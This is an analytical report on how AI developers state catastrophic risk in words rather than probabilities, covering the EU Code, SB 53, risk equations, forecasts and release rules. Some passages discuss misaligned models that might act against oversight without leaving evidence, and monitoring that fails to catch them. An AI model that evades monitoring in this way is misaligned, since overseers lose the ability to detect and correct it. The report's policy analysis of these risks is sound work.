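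Applying these scales to Anthropic's August claims gives a startling result. The company considers unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", which could mean up to 10% on one scale and up to 20% on the other. "Somewhat likely to be mitigated" is on neither scale, so suppose that it means 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that mitigation fails. If unmitigated misalignment always led to catastrophe, the chance of one could be as high as

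10% × 40% = 4%, or 20% × 40% = 8%.

Anthropic's wording allows for an overall risk of 8%, although the company almost certainly doesn't mean anything close to that when it calls the risk low. The 8% figure uses the top of each range, and the true figure could be thousands of times smaller.

Both scales are too coarse to use for rare disasters. The lowest step on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, and the lowest on the American scale covers 1 to 5%. For an event that could kill thousands of people, the difference between a chance of one in a hundred and one in a hundred thousand matters a great deal. A useful key for AI would need several steps below 1%. It would also have to state the period its probabilities cover and define "low risk", which combines probability with severity.

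Both institutions also separate how likely something is from how sure they are. The IPCC uses one set of terms for likelihood and another for confidence, and under the American standard, analysts are not to combine a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Anthropic combines them in "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". This wording does state the uncertainty explicitly, whereas the August change from "very low" to "low" made it part of the rating.

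No developer seems to publish a key that converts its risk ratings into probabilities. In February, Anthropic presented its four ratings in a table without giving a probability range for any of them. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't convert their risk words into probabilities either, and neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires developers to do so.

A developer could object that a key would suggest knowledge it doesn't have. Climate scientists can draw on long records and tested models, while nobody has observed a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI. If a company wrote that "very low" meant less than one in 10,000 a year, readers might assume that somebody had measured it. This is a serious worry, but wide ranges would reduce it, and the IPCC also allows estimates based on expert judgement. Whoever decided that the risk had risen from "very low" to "low" must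 also have had some idea of the boundary between them.

Even without giving numbers, a developer could describe what evidence would raise or lower a rating by one step. In the August report, several unnoticed break-ins were enough to raise the rating from "very low" to "low". If Anthropic had set out such conditions in February, readers would have known what the original rating assumed and could have checked whether the change in August was large enough.

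## Whether any published document gives a probability

The clearest published numerical probabilities of AI-related catastrophe come from researchers outside the companies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains no percentage, odds or range for any harm. Anthropic gave its overall risk ratings in words in six documents from 2026: the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the February and August Risk Reports, the April update on Mythos Preview, and the system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

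This finding covers only OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's overall ratings. Anthropic's reports are long, and a probability could appear in the argument about one pathway to harm but not in the overall rating.

### The numbers that do exist

Anthropic's February Risk Report comes close to giving a probability. It defines a grave case of sabotage as one that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, but the definition does not specify the likelihood before or after the sabotage. An increase from 0.1% to 0.15% would qualify, as would an increase from 10% to 15%.

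METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the template for developers who follow the EU Code, also includes a probability. As an example of a limit on total risk, METR quotes an academic proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which gives a tolerance of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. At that limit, the chance of at least one such event over five years would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), so METR presumably included the figure to show the format.

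*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), published by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives probabilities. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% under the assumption that AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

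| Source | Figure | Event | Period | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February Risk Report | Half as likely again, or more | Global catastrophe | Not fixed | Part of a definition |
| METR's template | At most 10% | A language model enables damage to critical infrastructure | One year | Example of a limit |
| IAPS's proposal | 0.01 percentage points | Biological catastrophe caused by AI | Not fixed | Example of a limit |
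| Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | One year | Median expert estimate |

Only the last row gives an estimate of how likely a harm is. But that estimate includes epidemics that people cause without help from AI, and it isn't for any one company's model.

### OpenAI's statement that it estimates probability

OpenAI says in its framework that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but it gives no figure there, or even a word like "unlikely". The framework's only other mention of probability, in a sentence on residual risk, includes neither.

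OpenAI may keep numerical estimates in its Model Reports, estimate probability only in words, or count a model's capability tier as the estimate. The framework is consistent with any of these, so a reader can't tell whether anyone at OpenAI has ever written down a percentage. OpenAI could say what form its estimates take without revealing the estimates themselves.

The statement also leaves out harmful manipulation, and OpenAI publishes no tiers for it either. The Code requires an estimate for every systemic risk a developer identifies, and manipulation is always one of them. The estimate can be a single word, so OpenAI may have met the requirement in its filing.

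### An equation with words in it

Anthropic's August Risk Report came closer to a calculation by writing the risk from misalignment as an equation. The equation starts with the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It then separates accidental misalignment from misalignment that someone engineers, and harm through the report's eight listed pathways from harm through any other.

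Anthropic covers accidental misalignment that works through the eight pathways in the most detail. It divides this into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Each kind contributes a product of three terms, which are in effect how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how likely Anthropic is to fail to stop it.

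The equation makes the argument easier to follow because Anthropic relies on different terms for different kinds of misalignment. Anthropic has already observed some misalignment, so its argument there depends on that misalignment being fairly harmless and easy to catch. Anthropic is much less confident that it could prevent harm from unknown misalignment that affects nearly everything, so it relies on such misalignment being very unlikely.

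But Anthropic describes the terms with phrases such as "low", "very low" and "somewhat low", which cannot be multiplied. Two readers could reasonably interpret this wording in ways that give results a thousand times apart. One might put the three terms at 0.1%, 10% and 10%, for a product of 0.001%, while another might choose 5%, 50% and 40%, for a product of 1%.

Describing risk in words also obscures how the terms depend on one another. Much of the argument rests on the claim that models are unlikely to be able to plan and act against oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is wrong, two terms would rise together, because the lack of observed misbehaviour would be much weaker evidence that models are well aligned, and monitoring would be less likely to catch models that misbehave.

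Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the claim is right, in which case severe misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and a 1% chance of escaping detection if it does. If the claim is wrong, both chances are 50%. The overall chance of undetected misalignment is

0.95 × (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.05 × (0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.26%.

An analyst who averaged each term separately would get 3.45% for both, and multiplying those averages gives only about 0.12%, which understates the risk by a factor of more than ten. A reviewer could spot this kind of mistake if the terms were given as numbers, but when both are given as "low", the reviewer can't tell whether Anthropic has allowed for the connection between them.

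### Forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier

Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the EU Code asks developers for one kind of forecast. For each risk for which it has defined tiers, a developer must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution, and the developer must justify it, including the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

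These are forecasts of capability. A developer could be 90% sure that one of its models will pass the next cyber tier within a year and still consider serious harm very unlikely, for example because it plans to give only vetted users access to that model.

METR's template shows how a developer could state a probability. It has a sentence with blanks for the percentage chance of exceeding the current cyber tier within some number of months, followed by blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. (The 10th percentile is the date by which the developer sees a 10% chance of having passed the tier.) For harm, the template has the developer promise to estimate probability and severity and lists the permitted formats, but it includes no blank for a percentage.

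The difference makes sense because capability often follows a trend that a developer can measure. One of METR's example tiers covers a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer's best model can manage two-hour challenges, and that length has been doubling every six months. Two more doublings would bring it to eight hours in a year. If the doubling time could plausibly be as short as four months or as long as nine, the range is eight to eighteen months. A developer with its own test results could do the same calculation in an afternoon.

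It is harder to decide what counts as passing the tier. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had crossed it. A company may stop being able to rule out a capability well before it can demonstrate that capability, so a useful forecast has to specify which of the two dates it predicts. It also has to use a fixed version of the tiers, because otherwise a company could rewrite them to keep its forecast from being proved wrong.

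The public version of OpenAI's framework contains no date, range or distribution of this kind. The Code doesn't require the forecast to appear in a public summary, so OpenAI may have made one without publishing it. The omission is also not evidence of what other developers publish.

Pooling could improve the forecasts. The Code lets a developer take into account surveys and aggregate forecasts that it produces with other providers. The signatories can already discuss this in the Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission says they set up to help them apply the Code consistently. The AI Office chairs it. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that forecasting, including estimates of when AI systems might reach higher levels of capability, was a key topic at the taskforce's third meeting, in March 2026.

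A pooled forecast can average out individual errors, and it reveals less about any one company's plans, but it may give a different probability from the one required under the Code. If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of passing a tier within six months, the chance that at least one does is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A government preparing for new cyberattacks needs the 67% figure, but under the Code each developer would report its own 20%. Developers that publish only a joint figure should say which of the two probabilities it is.

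The AI Office's later work has mostly concerned other parts of the Code. The taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered copyright, monitoring how people use models after release, and clauses that let a developer advance because a competitor has deployed something unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* doesn't mention forecasting. The monitoring discussion is still relevant because the Code requires developers to use their best efforts to draw on such monitoring for their timeline estimates.

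In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The AI Office has also sought experts for a workshop on evaluating models (European Commission, *Call for participants*). It doesn't appear to have issued a comparable checklist or a standard format for timeline forecasts, although such forecasts would be easier to standardise than estimates of harm.

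Numerical forecasts would also be easy to score. If a developer gives each of ten events a 20% chance, about two should happen. If seven do, the developer has greatly underestimated the risk. The Code already tells developers to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set safety margins, which they can do properly only if their past predictions were precise enough to check against what happened.

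### Reasons for keeping to words

Developers avoid numbers mainly because the science is immature. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments from June, says that the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "is young". It doesn't offer this as a defence of verbal ratings in particular, but it proposes no numerical format for the risk reports it asks governments to require. Those reports would be due at least every six months and would assess the risk that remains after safeguards.

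METR warns users of its template that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto the capacity for real-world harm. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". If the evidence was too weak to support that rating, it was also too weak to support a precise percentage.

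That is a good reason to avoid precise numbers, but it doesn't justify using words instead. "Very low" is also a claim about probability, and METR found that claim unsupported too. A company that is very unsure can publish a wide range. Even a range of 0.01% to 5% a year is useful, because it rules out the reading that the risk is one in a million and shows the public that the company can't exclude a risk most people would find alarming.

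A subtler worry is that a calculation can leave out the chance that the calculation is itself mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument about rare catastrophes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is badly flawed, and in that case the risk is 1%. The total is then

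0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or eleven times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. For very small probabilities, the reliability of the people and processes behind an estimate may matter more than the estimate.

This applies to AI developers. In April, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't think they posed significant safety risks for that model, but it considered the standard of rigour insufficient for more capable ones. A published risk estimate of one in a million would have been misleadingly low if it didn't account for such errors.

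Numerical estimates are also based on guesses that readers may mistake for measurements. A company can reduce this problem by publishing who made the estimates, how much they disagreed and what they assumed. Verbal ratings are based on the same guesses, but readers usually learn less about those guesses.

Developers may have legal or commercial reasons to describe risk in words rather than probabilities, although neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's proposals mention any. SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer words, and Anthropic's proposals could strengthen that reason. Under one option, an agency could fine a developer or stop it from deploying further models if the developer's own assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite its safeguards. Calling the risk "low" would imply that it isn't significant, whereas publishing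 a probability such as 2% a year would immediately invite an argument about whether it is.

Timeline forecasts raise a more obvious commercial problem, because a company that publicly says it expects to pass its next tier within four months tells its rivals something about its next model. The Code addresses much of this problem for forecasts filed with the AI Office, since EU confidentiality rules cover those filings and the signatories recognise that information about future developments is subject to change. Those protections don't help a company that publishes its forecast.

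Anthropic has proposed a standard for risk reports that would be easier to meet if the reports gave numbers. It wants an outsider to be able to reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all of the developer's information, and it wants independent evaluators to say publicly whether they disagree with the developer's overall assessment. If the developer and the evaluator both write "low", their estimates may still differ by a factor of a thousand, and readers would not know.

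### What quantitative risk models can do

Researchers have shown that it is at least possible to build the estimates developers don't publish. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, released *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which contains nine models of cyberattack scenarios. Each model connects an AI system's test scores to the harm attackers might do with that system.

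Each model breaks its scenario down into the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage when they succeed. The chance of success depends on the stages of an attack, which the researchers took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then asked how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI system with a given score on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

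Most of these answers can't come from data, so the researchers used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They also had language models play the part of experts, which is cheaper and lets them cover many more inputs. To combine the estimates, a computer picks a random value from the plausible range for each input, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final figure is. The researchers found that AI help made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, though the mechanisms differed between scenarios.

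The uncertainty in such a model grows quickly. In an invented scenario, 100 attackers each make two attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause €1 million of damage per success, so the expected damage is €10 million a year. Each of these four inputs could plausibly be three times higher or lower. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the result could be about nine times higher or lower (3 to the power √4), a range of roughly €1 million to €90 million. If the errors all go in the same direction, the result could be off by a factor of 81 (3⁴), a range of about €120,000 to €810 million.

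Even a range that wide can be useful, because a developer can see from the risk model which inputs make it wide. If most of the uncertainty comes from the number of attackers, the developer will learn more by studying misuse of its existing AI models than by running another hacking test. It can also use the risk model to compare safeguards. For example, a filter that halves the chance of a successful attack halves the expected damage, whatever the other inputs are, as long as the filter doesn't affect those inputs.

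In SaferAI's risk models, the step from a benchmark score to an attacker's success rests on judgement and has not been validated. Language models that act as experts may also share the same mistakes, because they learned from much of the same text, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people. But cyberattacks are frequent enough that researchers could compare a risk model's estimates with later incidents and correct the model.

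This is much harder for biology. Suppose one analyst accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's lower figure of 0.3% a year for a large human-caused epidemic, and another accepts the higher figure of 1.5%. The first would put the chance of ten years without such an epidemic at 97%, and the second at 86%. If ten years pass without one, the evidence favours the first analyst by a ratio of only 97 to 86, which should hardly change anyone's mind. The estimates could be wrong by a factor of five for decades without anyone being able to tell.

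The estimates can still inform decisions in the meantime. Taken at face value, the rise in the median from 0.3% to 1.5% implies at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). The median expert also thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together reduce the risk to 0.4%. Even a policymaker who doubts the exact figures can see that the experts expected these measures to remove most of the added risk, which a change from "low" to "very low" could not have conveyed.

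Most of the experts in the same survey didn't expect an AI model to match the team of virologists until after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts' higher risk estimate of 1.5% was conditional on this capability, so it already applied when the study came out, at least for models without adequate safeguards.

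## How a risk level becomes a decision to release

Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before a tier, a rating or a probability can settle whether to release a model. Under Commitment 4 of the EU Code, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, signatories must specify their criteria for accepting risk, determine whether a model's risks meet them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. SB 53 requires less. A large developer must describe how it reviews its assessments before it deploys a model, but the law doesn't prescribe what the review must find.

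### Safety margins and overall risk

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires developers to apply their criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the chance that a model becomes more capable after testing, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that people get round the safeguards.

Engineers usually express a margin as a ratio. If a lift cable breaks at 5,000 kg and the operator allows loads of up to 1,000 kg, the safety factor is five. A developer could do the same with risk. Suppose it will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and its past estimates have sometimes been five times too low. It should then release a model only if it estimates the chance at 1 in 5,000 or less. A developer without a numerical tolerance can't do this calculation, so it has to express its margin another way.

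Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, and OpenAI treats a model as having reached a tier when it can't rule out that it has. Both margins apply to the model's capabilities and bring in safeguards sooner. But release also depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which the developer can misjudge too. If a filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests in tests but 3% in real use, three times as many get through as the developer expected, while the model's tier stays the same.

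OpenAI says it also considers safety margins when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards, but its only example is the rule about tiers. Google DeepMind, in wording very close to the Code's, lists later capability gains and safeguard failures among the factors it could consider at this stage. It doesn't say how much allowance it makes for them.

The Code also requires developers to judge overall risk, because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If a developer accepted a 1% yearly chance of disaster from each of four independent risks, the yearly chance of at least one would be 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴). Capability tiers don't combine like this, so a model in Tier 2 for cyber and Tier 1 for everything else has no overall tier.

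Under METR's template for the Code, developers judge each risk and the overall risk. Google DeepMind's acceptance rules deal with each capability level separately and include no step for judging overall risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI staff member, suggests that the company explain how it assesses the overall risk from its models. Anthropic promises in its voluntary policy to include an overall assessment in each Risk Report.

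### Google DeepMind's rules

Google DeepMind decides which conditions apply according to the level a model has reached:

| Finding | Condition for outside release | Condition for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Below every tracked and critical level | None | None |
| Tracked level for CBRN | Acceptable residual risk and adequate security | Adequate security |
| Critical level for misuse | The same, supported by a safety case | Adequate security |
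| Tracked level for stealth | Acceptable residual risk, or a model very unlikely to have the dangerous tendencies; adequate security | The same for high-risk uses |
| Critical level for AI research | Acceptable residual risk, supported by a safety case; adequate security | The same for high-risk uses |

High-risk internal uses include building the company's security systems and automating AI research. Google DeepMind thinks background checks and access restrictions adequately address the risk of misuse by its own staff.

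In the first row, Google DeepMind deems a model below every level acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This reasoning is more convincing for CBRN than for cyber. A model just short of the critical level for CBRN would probably have reached the tracked level, so the company would still assess its residual risk. Cyber has no tracked level, so a model just short of the critical cyber level needs no residual risk assessment under these rules, although it may have set off an alert and prompted a response plan.

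At a critical level, the company must also write a safety case, which it defines as an "assessable argument" that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For example, a developer might claim that releasing a model won't materially increase the chance of a novice making a known pathogen. It could argue in support that filters block nearly all relevant requests, monitoring catches most people who keep trying, and the few answers that get through are too incomplete to be much use. A reviewer can challenge each step, for instance by asking whether the filters work in every language.

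An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. It can also let a small group of trusted testers use a model without a full capability assessment if it considers the risk of that limited release acceptable. The GovAI reviewer criticizes the framework for not identifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. This gap is serious because two careful people could reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

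Google DeepMind says its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Presumably, a safeguard's effect on innovation can therefore influence whether the company considers it necessary, but the framework doesn't specify how much safety the company would give up for how much innovation.

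### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI starts from the tier, adds safeguards suited to the model and its planned release, and then considers the "scale and probability of harm" that remain. If the residual risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy the model unless further safeguards bring it down. If the risk is within those levels, the company may approve the model for deployment, further development and internal use.

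OpenAI's rule is better than one based on tiers alone because it counts both probability and severity. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighs one against the other. A 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths both have an expected toll of one death, yet OpenAI could accept both or reject only the second without breaking its rule.

OpenAI treats a model as having reached a tier if it can't rule that tier out, but this doesn't determine whether it releases the model. For example, it can still release a model it treats as Tier 2 in biology if the safeguards are suitable. As tests become too easy for new models, OpenAI will be able to rule out fewer tiers, and more of its release decisions will depend on how well the safeguards work.

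OpenAI also documents why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. The document draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts. Publishing the conditions would be very useful to the public. For example, if OpenAI published that its justification for a model would fail once a jailbreak worked on most biology questions, outsiders could watch for such a jailbreak.

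### Anthropic's compliance framework and voluntary policy

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers the company's legal duties, but the announcement outlining it doesn't include the test for whether a remaining risk is acceptable. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic has committed to having such a test and basing its decisions on it.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a similar rule. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". It dropped that commitment in version 3, in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused for safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

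Under the current version of its policy, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains in a Risk Report whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Whether the benefits justify the risk is a different question from whether the risk is below an acceptable level. Somebody could think a 2% chance of disaster far too high to be acceptable in itself, but still support a release because the model would speed up research on preventing worse disasters. The Code would still require Anthropic to find the risk acceptable, so the policy and the Code could in principle lead to different decisions about the same model.

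Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until it can too. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, the situation that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

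In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious. A Risk Report that calls the risk too high but justifies the release anyway would attract much less attention. The two GovAI researchers viewed the new policy more positively on closer reading, particularly because they thought the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals would make Anthropic more transparent. They were also less concerned than others about the lost promise, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep it.

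Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing those consequences should make its findings more honest, but it also means they restrain the company less. Anthropic raised three of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" between February and September 2026 and continued to release models, though it said it had no plan to release the stronger Model 2. The higher ratings are some evidence that the company now finds it easier to report bad news. They don't show that the old policy would have stopped a release, since it might also have accepted a "low" risk.

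### Comparisons with other developers' models

Google DeepMind may also consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards. Similarly, the company may consider its protection against model theft adequate if that protection matches that of comparable models, even if it falls short of the level the company recommends.

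Google DeepMind defines its critical misuse levels by comparison with a world without generative AI, but it may judge a release by comparison with a world that already has its rivals' models. A model can therefore reach a critical level and still add little risk to a world that already has those models.

The reasoning is sound for a single release, because an attacker who already has an unfiltered model gains little from a filtered one, but it works badly when every company uses it. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% if at least one is available. Withdrawing one model would leave the chance at 2%, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, even though withdrawing all five would remove the entire 2%.

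In practice, models are not perfect substitutes for one another. An extra model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to break, and a company that withdraws may put pressure on others to follow. A developer that counts only the immediate effect of its release will miss both of these effects.

Anthropic has stricter conditions for using this argument. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on its own contribution being small, it must publish a comparison with competitors, an account of the benefits, and the steps it took to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. In the example, the public would learn about the 2% and could press for regulation, but the risk would remain until somebody acted.

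### How much risk "acceptable" permits

Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI gives a numerical risk tolerance in its acceptance rules. Google DeepMind comes closest to defining one in its glossary, which says that its capability levels determine the acceptable levels of residual risk "as relevant". But it defines the capability levels with words such as "severe" and "significant", so the reader still doesn't know what likelihood of severe harm it accepts.

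This allows two companies with very different attitudes to risk to publish the same rule. Suppose one would release a model with at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing thousands of people, and the other would accept a chance as high as 1 in 100. Both could honestly promise to release only models whose risk is acceptable, and a reader who trusted both promises still couldn't tell that the second company would tolerate a thousand times as much risk.

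Secondary descriptions can make the rules sound more definite than they are. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises Measure 4.1 as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". Readers could easily take this to mean a limit on the chance of harm, but a developer can meet the measure with capability tiers. Similarly, Anthropic said its new Risk Reports "quantify risk", although it gave the February ratings in words.

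In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it estimated the harm in CBRN scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It called the estimates "highly uncertain" because of the lack of data, and used them to decide which scenarios to prioritise. A rough estimate can show that one scenario is much worse than another without being accurate enough to show that a model is safe. But a company that uses rough estimates to prioritise scenarios could also publish a rough range for the most harm it would accept.

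A defender of the current approach could reply that outsiders can examine a documented argument without a number, and there is good evidence for this. METR concluded, without needing a probability, that Anthropic's February argument about automated research didn't adequately support its rating. Anthropic also discovered that its bioweapon filters had been off for a group of contractors, which undermined any argument that assumed the filters covered everyone. In cases like these, a precise figure might even have distracted reviewers from the faulty assumption.

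Examining an argument is a good way to find a broken step, but it is much less useful when every step holds and some risk remains, as it nearly always will. A reviewer may agree that the filters work, that monitoring catches most attackers, and that a few will still succeed. The reviewer then has to decide whether "a few" is too many, and without a stated tolerance can only apply a personal one.

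A published tolerance would also make a company more tempted to settle on an estimate that permits the release. The tolerance would be more useful if the company also had to publish the argument behind its estimate, so that reviewers could check the assumptions.

### Adding up the risk of many releases

A risk that seems acceptable for one release may not be acceptable when a company, or a whole industry, takes it again and again. As an illustration, suppose developers release 50 models, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster during its time on the market. The chance that none does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 50 times, so the chance of at least one disaster is

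1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

To keep the total below 1%, the developers would have to limit each release to a chance of about 1 in 5,000. A regulator could use this calculation to set a limit for each model, but only if developers stated their risks as numbers.

The same calculation can't be done with labels. If all 50 models have a "very low" risk, the combined risk depends on what the label means:

| Chance per release, if "very low" means | At least one disaster in 50 releases | At least one in 200 releases |
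|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% |

The models may not fail independently. If all 50 used the same filter and could fail only through the same flaw, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 in 1,000, but if one model failed, all 50 would. The expected number of disasters is 0.05 whether the failures are independent or shared. Real models probably fall between these two cases, since developers use similar methods but build their systems separately.

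Anthropic avoids part of the problem by covering all its public models in each Risk Report, so it can consider their risks together. This approach doesn't account for other companies' models or the risk that builds up over successive reports. When Google DeepMind updates a model, it compares the new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, so a series of small improvements can eventually trigger another full assessment. This rule accounts for accumulated capability gains, but the company has no similar rule for adding up the risks it has already accepted.

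### Whether outsiders can enforce the wording

Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, a vaguely worded release rule creates a vague legal duty. Someone with access to Google DeepMind's records could easily check some parts of its rules, such as whether it wrote a safety case for a model at a critical level. It would be much harder to prove that the company had accepted an unacceptable risk, unless its own staff had called the risk unacceptable in writing.

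Threshold wording can cause similar trouble. Until February 2026, one threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy covered models able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had mitigated the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

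The threshold did not require a sabotage report on the model, but Anthropic published a detailed one, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy replaced the threshold with one based on the pace of AI progress. To show that Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold, a critic would have had to establish what "fully" meant and which tasks an entry-level researcher does. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the critic would have had to show that Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed it, which might have been easier.

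A policy's exceptions can matter as much as its thresholds. Williams and Freund recount that the first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Many readers apparently took Anthropic's promise to pause as binding, and people still disagree about how strong it was.

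A company can be unsure what its own policy requires. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, and conceded that the policy was ambiguous and might have required an update. Anthropic thought the new tests were better, but a regulator would have had to settle what the policy required before deciding whether the company had complied.

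## How uniform the practice is across developers

The largest developers structure their frameworks in much the same way. They look for similar dangers, sort models by what they can do, and leave the final judgement to senior staff. But they don't share a scale, and the name of a level is a poor guide to what it means.

The table compares nine developers. Its entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta draw partly on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit and seven outside reviewers grade AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. "None reported" means that the main surveys of the frameworks don't mention any. A question mark means that public descriptions of the document don't settle the point.

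| Developer | Document | Regime named | Form of risk level | Levels per risk | Numeric cut-offs | Probability of harm | Forecast dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, March 2026 | SB 53 and other rules | Capability tiers | 2 | None reported | None reported | ? |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | SB 53 and EU Code | Capability tiers | 3; none for manipulation | Set but unpublished | None | None |
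| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | ? | Critical and tracked levels | 1 or 2 | Set but unpublished | None reported | ? |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | ? | Risk thresholds | 3 | Some; values unpublished | None reported | ? |
| xAI | Frontier AI Framework, June 2026 | ? | Tiers mentioned but not described | ? | Earlier limits dropped | Estimate promised; no figure | ? |
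| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, 2025 version | ? | Low to critical | 4 | None reported | None reported | ? |
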